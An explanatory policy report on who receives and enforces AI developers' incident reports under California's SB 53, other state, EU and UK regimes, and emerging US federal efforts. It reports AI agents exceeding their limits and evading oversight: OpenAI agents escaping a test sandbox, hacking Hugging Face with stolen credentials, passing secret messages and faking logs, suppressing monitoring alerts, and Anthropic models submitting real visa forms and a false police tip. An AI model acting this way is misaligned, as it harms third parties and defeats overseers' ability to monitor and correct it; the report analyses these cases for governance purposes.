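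## Who receives AI developers' reports under the laws in force, and who can punish them?

Companies that build advanced AI systems usually see the dangers first because they test each new model before release, and few officials can watch these tests. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the first American law of its kind, which requires developers to report certain serious failures to the state. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and the attorney general can sue for penalties. Collection and enforcement are therefore separate, but the law puts no barrier between the two offices.

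### What California developers must report

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

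- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or takes them, and a person dies or is injured;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to make it do so.

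A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

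The first three kinds of incident require that harm has already happened, and the state would probably hear about most of it anyway. Only the fourth covers near misses, which an agency depends most on the firm to disclose.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to OES. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to OES needs only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer could meet those requirements without explaining the cause, which is what other companies would most need to know.

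Large developers must also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The state could learn of a danger from these summaries before an incident. The public can report incidents through the same portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* places with the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

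SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the summaries from California's public records law. The legislature justified this by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention candour, the usual argument for secrecy in aviation and medicine. From 2027 OES must give the governor and legislature an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the developers. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, so most of the information that SB 53 makes public comes from documents that the companies write for that purpose.

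Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, by filing a civil lawsuit. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, making a false statement about its risks, or failing to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalties for them.

### How the attorney general lost the reports

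Under an earlier version of the bill, the attorney general would have received and reviewed the reports, sued for penalties, and written rules on which developers the law covered, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that July. The committee also proposed that he publish the annual summary, which would have put nearly all of these functions in a single office.

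By September the bill named OES as the collector of reports. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to write rules. The list does not include the change of collector. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, mentioned the new collector in his statement to the committee but gave no reason for the change.

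The committee wrote that the reporting system should foster "greater cooperation between government and the private sector". An agency that collects reports but cannot sue would suit that aim, but the committee did not make that connection. OES also runs the state's cybersecurity centre and coordinates its response to disasters, so lawmakers may instead have thought it better equipped than a law office to handle an emergency.

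The list does explain another change, which reduced the incidents the state would learn about. The July version counted as an incident any loss of control that damaged property or money rights, with no minimum amount. It also counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any deception of the developer outside a test designed to produce it, even if the deception did not show a greater catastrophic risk. As one of the concessions to opponents, lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

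### Nothing keeps a report from the attorney general

OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The attorney general's office is a state agency, and nothing in the Act stops OES from sending it reports or the attorney general from using them in court. The exemption from public records law prevents journalists and competitors from obtaining the reports under that law, but it does not restrict the attorney general, who can sue.

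SB 53 contains no use restriction like the one in the federal cyber incident act, and no safe harbour for a developer that reports promptly. The internal-risk summaries have slightly more protection. OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause on passing reports to other agencies does not mention the summaries. But the Act does not forbid the attorney general from demanding them in a lawsuit.

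Suppose a large developer discovers that a model hid its activity from a monitoring tool, and that staff skipped checks promised in the company's published framework. If the developer reports the incident, it could have to pay $1 million for breaking the framework. If it stays silent and the attorney general finds out, he could seek that $1 million plus another $1 million for failing to report. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, silence costs $200,000 on average. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent.

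That assumes the attorney general would always win the maximum penalty, and a company with $500 million in revenue may worry more about its reputation than about either sum. Employees also make it more likely that violations will be discovered. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation, or about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. The attorney general can therefore get evidence from inside the company without going through OES, although lawmakers removed contractors from the protection.

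A separate collector still makes some difference. An OES engineer can ask a developer what went wrong without a government lawyer on the call, and the attorney general does not automatically see every report. But a careful company lawyer would assume that the attorney general might read any of them.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It ran the test in a sandbox, a closed computer environment whose only outside connection was an internal service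 for fetching software.

The agents found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and apparently inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. They got in partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over five days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

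At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow's conclusion is easy to follow for three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody died or was injured and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth, deception, is harder to rule out. Independent investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED took it to be. The incident would still have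 had to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the Act does not define. A company could reasonably have decided that it did not have to report the incident, though another reader could have concluded that it did.

The July 2025 version would probably have covered the breach, because cleaning up after a hack usually costs a company money. Its deception clause would also have been easier to meet. The report would have gone to the attorney general, so California replaced a broad duty to report to an enforcer with a narrow duty to report to someone else. For this incident, the narrower definition mattered more than the choice of collector.

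Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, a broader bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress, so he had an interest in saying so. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it called for SB 53 to be strengthened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. That requirement would cover an attack like this one, but it would help the state only if developers also had to report what they found.

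No report was required, so the public account came from Hugging Face, OpenAI, and investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. The investigators' work covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. An agency with its own powers could have asked about both.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders could not check, because the reports are secret and the first annual summary was not due until 2027.

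### The attorney general's own investigation

Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need a report from OES to open an investigation. He announced a formal one in September 2026 and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he also invited anyone with information about similar incidents to contact his office, which was then collecting information as well as enforcing the law.

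California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about how closely it supervised the tests. No court has ruled on the allegations. He wants an order changing how OpenAI works and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation he proves. If an agency collecting safety information had persuaded him not to seek SB 53's penalties, it still could not have protected OpenAI from these older laws unless he also agreed not to enforce them.

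Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators there had been more than 80. The larger figure counts cases of lost control, which were not necessarily successful attacks. If that figure is right, investigators learned of dozens of incidents that neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had made public.

California had less success getting details. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, reported that Bonta said at a press conference that OpenAI had not given detailed information about dozens of the other incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes a passage of the complaint in which he wrote that the company had answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.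 OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had found.

A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to answer narrowly, as a bank does when an enforcement lawyer joins an examination. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have disclosed more to a collector that could not penalise it. The same facts could have reached the attorney general later, and a collector without subpoena power could not have forced the company to answer.

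The suit may also affect what developers volunteer. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers will notice that he used a voluntary disclosure as evidence, but also that he accused OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so publishing less carries a legal risk too.

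### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws inspired by SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office to oversee developers within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

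New York also keeps the power to sue separate from oversight of developers, but it gave the oversight role to the Department of Financial Services, which regularly fines banks and insurers. The department's staff are used to treating a company's filing as possible evidence, so they may be better than an emergency agency at spotting a misleading report. Developers may also be more guarded with them. New York's general public records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release would interfere with an investigation. These exemptions limit what the public can see, but they do not stop one state office from using what another has collected.

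Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor could change a developer's incentives more than a new collector would. If an outsider reads the company's records every year, a hidden incident is more likely to be discovered, and in the worked example above, reporting is the better choice for the developer once the chance of discovery passes 50 per cent. The benefit depends on what the auditor examines and whom it tells. An auditor that relies on the developer for its next contract may hesitate to report problems to the state.

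*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, describes SB 53 as an attempt to let companies design their own safety practices while officials check their claims. The writers are sympathetic to the law, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group whose recommendations shaped it. They still conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials cannot check a company's account of an incident if they do not know it happened.

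### The European AI Office

In the European Union, one body collects reports, advises and investigates. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which alone enforces these duties.

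A serious incident under the Act includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An incident can qualify without killing dozens of people or causing a billion euros in damage. But the Act, like SB 53, mainly requires reports of harm that has occurred.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

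Cooperation comes through the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the AI Office's support and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and they promise to give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model's risks. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

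The five-day deadline might cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and OpenAI's agents ran on both a released model and unreleased ones. A provider could argue that it has no duty to report what an unreleased research model does in a test.

Providers that sign the Code can still be punished, but the Commission takes their commitments under it into account when it sets a fine. The Commission also promised signatories a more collaborative approach during the first year, before it had the power to fine anyone. The Act lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission orders a change. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Meta refused to sign the Code but has the same duties under the Act.

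This design follows Ayres and Braithwaite's argument for joint powers. The officials who receive a company's report of a fault can accept the repair it proposes, or demand the underlying documents if they doubt its account. But the company's lawyers will know that everything they send goes to an office serving the body that sets the fines. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential information, but it does not thereby bar the Commission from using a report against the company that wrote it.

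A 2014 EU regulation restricts how authorities may use aviation safety reports. The AI Act has no equivalent for developers' incident reports. One reason to treat the two differently is that the aviation rule mainly protects individual pilots and mechanics, while the AI Act deals with some of the richest companies in the world. But these companies can also afford lawyers to remove useful details from their reports. The power to fine is too new to know which effect will be larger.

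### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models with their developers' agreement. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a penalty. Its staff can often learn things that a written incident report would leave out, because they run the tests themselves.

Much like the American Bureau of Mines in 1910, the Institute depends on companies' cooperation, because a developer can decline a test or limit what the testers see. Developers have some reasons to agree. The Institute has specialists in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons whom a company may struggle to hire, and a company that refuses may look as if it has something to hide. The Institute can publish findings, but a developer embarrassed by them may give it less access next time.

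No British law requires AI developers to report incidents to the Institute. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, the victim has the clearest duties. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that British and EU rules on reporting data breaches apply even when the attacker is an AI agent, but that the law is less clear about who is responsible for what the agent did. A hacked company might therefore have to tell the data protection regulator that it had lost personal data, while the developer whose agents took the data would have no similar duty to tell the Institute.

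The Institute resembles a third-party collector, but it cannot rely on de-identification as NASA does, because testers need to know whose model they are testing. It is also part of a government department, and its promises of confidentiality depend largely on agreements. A later government could give it powers to compel or punish developers, who would then have to reconsider what they show it.

| Arrangement | Collector | Enforcer | Publication | Use restriction |
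|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, July 2025 version of SB 53 | Attorney general | Attorney general | Annual anonymised summary, proposed by the committee | None in the committee's outline |
| California, SB 53 as enacted | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general for employees' reports | Attorney general | Annual anonymised summaries to the governor and legislature; reports exempt from public records law | None; the collector may pass incident reports to other state agencies |
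| European Union, AI Act | AI Office, part of the Commission | Commission | No routine publication of incident reports; trade secrets protected | No bar on using a report to support a fine |
| United Kingdom, AI Security Institute | The Institute, through tests that developers agree to | None for the Institute's own work; other regulators enforce their own laws | Some test findings | Depends on agreements with developers |

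## What reporting system is the US federal government building for AI?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no federal office was responsible for receiving reports about dangerous behaviour by AI models. A Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September found no general federal law requiring developers to disclose such behaviour before it caused concrete harm. In October the White House demanded immediate reports and assigned an official to design a process for them. He was still designing it in mid-November, when his colleagues suggested that regulators be more lenient with some companies that suffer AI-driven attacks.

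### Enforcers without a collector

Developers already had some narrower duties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But OpenAI and Anthropic were private that summer, and a developer that saw alarming behaviour in a test might not have had to report it to anyone.

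Federal officials could already punish AI developers for some misconduct before the government had an agency to collect safety information from them. As CNA explained, the FTC could act against a company that hid known dangers or made false claims about its safeguards. The Justice Department could use fraud or computer crime laws and argue that a developer had knowingly or recklessly let its system commit an offence.

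Officials relied mainly on what developers chose to share. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works with developers by voluntary agreement. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models before release. According to Insurance Journal (2026), his adviser David Sacks welcomed a cut in its timetable from 90 days to 30, saying it let companies take part without delaying new models. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes another new channel called Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the Treasury helps run for software flaws that AI models discover.

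Developers took a risk even when they gave the government access voluntarily. According to a July report in Claims Journal, the government had imposed export controls in June that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily. OpenAI had made significant changes to another model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which administers most export controls on commercial technology, so if a developer shows NIST's staff a dangerous capability, the department may be able to restrict the model.

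### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered officials that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four commitments: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor. The accord is voluntary, and none of its commitments requires a company to report to the government.

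Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for making recommendations, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The recommendations are therefore due in mid-February 2027.

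Trump also wants the Force to keep America ahead in AI. Clayton, who had already rejected a pause in developing advanced models, compared the job to early aviation. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But Congress later took the duty to promote aviation away from the FAA, and coal miners' unions distrusted the Interior Department for a similar reason. A developer may welcome reporting to officials who want it to succeed, but the public may doubt that those officials would act on a report if that meant halting an important model.

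The task force has no seat for CISA, the agency that would collect reports under the 2022 cyber incident act. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out the omission a day after Trump's announcement. Officials who have never run an incident reporting system might therefore design the one for AI without CISA, which has spent four years preparing one for cyber incidents.

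### Anthropic's reports and the government's answer

That autumn Anthropic told the government that its models had taken several actions nobody had asked for. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

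In July a model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic had taken about two months to detect and report it.

Nobody was hurt in either case, and California's law probably did not require anyone to report them. But each left a trace on someone else's computer, and such traces sometimes lead outsiders to the developer. A November Reuters report, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, notes that companies often disclosed similar incidents weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

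Within days, the Force said in a statement to the news site Axios that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was a national security duty. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* that Clayton demanded immediate and full transparency towards the affected organisations and the public. The Force also expected Anthropic to make amends to those affected, and companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement.

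The government thus used one statement to ask for the same facts for publicity, repair and possible prosecution. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the statement didn't cite a penalty or a way of checking compliance. The statement could not by itself create a legal duty to report, though a company with government contracts or a pending federal investigation might treat it as binding.

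Other developers might conclude that Anthropic had volunteered information and received a public warning in return. But part of the criticism was about delay, so they could also conclude that reporting earlier would have gone better. The Force would have encouraged earlier reports more clearly if it had said how it would treat developers that reported promptly.

Clayton went further in a television interview on 17 October, saying, "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making reports compulsory, and said a company was responsible if its product hacked a website. He also called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the industry, but a company's lawyer would find it hard to advise candour with an official who had just described the government's role as policing.

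### Three committees in one Force

At its first formal meeting, the task force set up three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Michael's job includes developing ways for companies to give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

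The Force gave the jobs of designing the reporting system and enforcing the law to different people, but they are colleagues on the same small body. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, was already investigating the industry, and an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC then laid the groundwork for legal action over the safety of AI products, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Arabic by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. A developer that sends an early warning to Michael's committee has to consider whether Ferguson's staff will see it.

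Kupor has said he plans to work with existing enforcers (the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC) to tell companies what current civil and criminal law requires of them (The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*). Legal experts warned that this would be difficult, because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. The SEC will have more say over developers that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic applied to do in October.

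Kupor does not want to depend on self-reporting either. "We’re not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he told CNBC, according to MeriTalk. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce. These audits, like those in Illinois, could make reporting more attractive. But if the auditor reports only to the board, the government will learn what the auditor found only if it asks the right question.

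The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that this group organises the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities and writes guidance on prosecutions. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, so information can pass easily between the officials who design the reports and those who prosecute.

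The contact could also help developers. Prosecutors who know what Michael is asking for could write guidance that gives credit to companies that report. The guidance planned in the memorandum, on how prosecutors should evaluate a company's compliance measures, would be a natural place to promise that credit.

### The October guidance

The day after the Force's first meeting, the National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents (NSA, 2026). The NSA is an intelligence agency that also defends government networks. NIST's centre had by then changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

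The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or security measures its operator has set. The AI system causes the incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system is the target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives examples outside computing, such as an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery.

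"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident. This could complicate reporting, because a company may need weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved. Michael's committee is looking at a wider range of problems, including jailbreaks.

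A control near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Hoefer notes that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance is therefore much broader than California's law, under which most kinds of incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. If an agent got past a monitor but stopped before touching anything else, the event could count as a control incident under the federal guidance and never be reported to California's emergency office.

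The practices ask companies to meet any legal duty to report to CISA, and to volunteer details of control incidents and near misses to NIST's centre and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They also ask companies to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). Hoefer adds that companies should preserve evidence, find the root cause and write an after-action report. An engineer at another company would learn much more from these documents than from the few facts that California requires.

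Neither NIST nor the NSA can fine a developer, so both are reasonable places to send a candid report. But voluntary guidance cannot stop another agency from using what a company sends. Hoefer warns that a full account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The early public disclosure that the practices encourage would give prosecutors and plaintiffs part of that account directly.

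### What the Force recommended in November

The Force met again on 12 November. Emergent, a company that sells tools for building software, then published *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which dated the meeting to 14 November and described a 12-month safe harbour for AI companies that report incidents. News organisations gave different accounts of who would benefit.

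According to Reuters, an administration spokesperson said members had discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Michael separately described progress on national standards for AI developers' safety reports. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller wrote that the liability relief was for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, and quoted the Force as saying that these companies had "reasonable protections in place" only a short time ago.

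An official who asked not to be named told Bloomberg, according to Shorouk News, that the Force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer. He said the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. The Force's own wording, as Geller quotes it, fits the victims of attacks better than the developers of the AI systems that carry them out. A developer could still benefit from the limit if somebody else's AI system broke into its network.

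The exact terms are unclear. Neither Reuters nor Shorouk News reports a deadline for reporting or any exclusions, such as one for a company that had ignored a known flaw. The Force only made a recommendation, so each agency decides whether to follow it. Ferguson could apply it at the FTC, but the Force cannot bind state officials or private plaintiffs. California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days after the meeting.

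It also matters whether a company must report to get the relief. Suppose a power company suffers an attack that no outsider has noticed. Its regulator has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, and would then fine the company $2 million for weak security. Reporting costs $2 million and silence costs $200,000 on average, so the company stays silent. If the regulator waives the fine only for companies that report, reporting costs nothing and silence still costs $200,000. If it waives the fine for every company that AI overwhelmed, silence costs nothing either, and the company's only reason to report is to get or give help. This broader relief might be fair to victims, but it would do little to bring in reports from companies that wanted to avoid attention.

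Another problem with a 12-month limit is that the relief may end before a regulator decides the case of a company that reported in the eleventh month. The company would want a written promise that covers every report it makes during the year, however long the investigation takes.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire again in December. Its protection for sharing information about cyber threats also doesn't clearly cover every AI control incident. A stolen password clearly counts as such information, but a model that fills in the wrong visa form is harder to classify.

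### Bills in Congress and a watchdog modelled on FINRA

Only Congress could create a general federal duty to report and give the reports firm legal protection. By September a member had introduced a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. This duty would cover some of the near misses that California's law leaves out, but it would be hard to enforce when nobody outside the company had seen the behaviour.

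Senators were also considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand evidence that a company was taking reasonable precautions. This would give the secretary, whose department houses NIST's voluntary centre, an enforcement role. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. The Accord says that turning its commitments into law may make sense over time, but it does not ask Congress to act now.

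In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order To Promote National AI Policy Framework*). The same order led the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the department has since merged that group into its Super Intelligence Task Force. The department may have to decide whether to challenge a state's reporting law while investigating the companies that the law covers.

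In July, officials considered an independent watchdog instead. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for a new regulator that would vet AI models and report to the SEC, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does. FINRA is a private body funded by brokerage firms. It examines those firms and can fine or expel them, under the SEC's supervision.

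Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that week. A body of independent technical experts would review models, industry would pay for its staff and computing power, and the government would oversee it. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea. Industry money could attract specialists whom an agency struggles to hire, but the experts would be judging the companies that paid them.

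Both plans concern tests of models more than reports of incidents. Bessent's version left open which tests the regulator would run, how it would pay for them and what the SEC would do. If Congress copied FINRA closely, the same body would examine developers and punish them. An industry body that imposed no penalties would be closer to the nuclear companies' institute, which shares lessons among plants and keeps their ratings private. In July, Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and by October the White House had chosen the Accord and the Force.

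### From a report to a case

Developers now face several federal channels with different rules.

| Channel | Who receives the information | What it covers | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October guidance | NIST's centre and the NSA | Control incidents and near misses | No |
| Michael's process | Federal officials, still to be settled | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | Clayton is considering it |
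| Gold Eagle | A clearinghouse that the Treasury helps to run | Software flaws that AI models find | No |
| SEC rule | Investors | Cyber incidents that matter to investors | Yes, for public companies |
| Cyber incident act | CISA | Cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies | Yes, once the final rule takes effect |

Developers can report to NIST and the NSA, which have no power to punish them, while the agencies that do, the FTC and the Justice Department, are not the first to receive the reports. This resembles the separation between NASA and the FAA, but NASA returns its only record of a pilot's name to her, and FAA rules restrict the use of her report. NIST needs to know whose model escaped, and its guidance gives the developer no equivalent protection. The president also appointed the leaders of all four agencies, and a president has overridden this kind of separation before.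 James Garfield's Bureau of Corporations was outside the Justice Department, but Roosevelt ordered him to hand over the meatpackers' evidence.

Companies can still cooperate when they have little to lose by sharing information. In early December the government and most of the large technology companies urged organisations to replace their encryption because of advances in AI. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something he could not yet describe. Windows Central's *Do not ignore this. This is no longer a drill* infers that AI companies had made an important discovery about encryption. If so, they shared it with officials and other firms before the public knew the details. But sharing such a discovery does not expose a developer to the penalties it might face for letting an agent escape.

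Developers also have to consider how long an official's assurances will last. The White House had put National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Clayton in charge of carrying out the Accord. According to *Is This World War III, Fought In Code?* (Eastman, 2026), the White House removed Cairncross in late November, and CBS News reported that he had been fired. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. US Steel and International Harvester had relied on Roosevelt's word when they opened their books, but Taft's administration later sued both companies.

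## How would the proposed AI reporting bodies be organised?

In August 2026, a group of technology companies published a draft plan for their own exchange for reports of dangerous AI behaviour. The federal government still had no system for collecting such reports. Researchers have suggested changing the laws that already require reports, or creating an independent accident investigator. The plans differ most in who would see a developer's full account and what would protect the developer after giving it.

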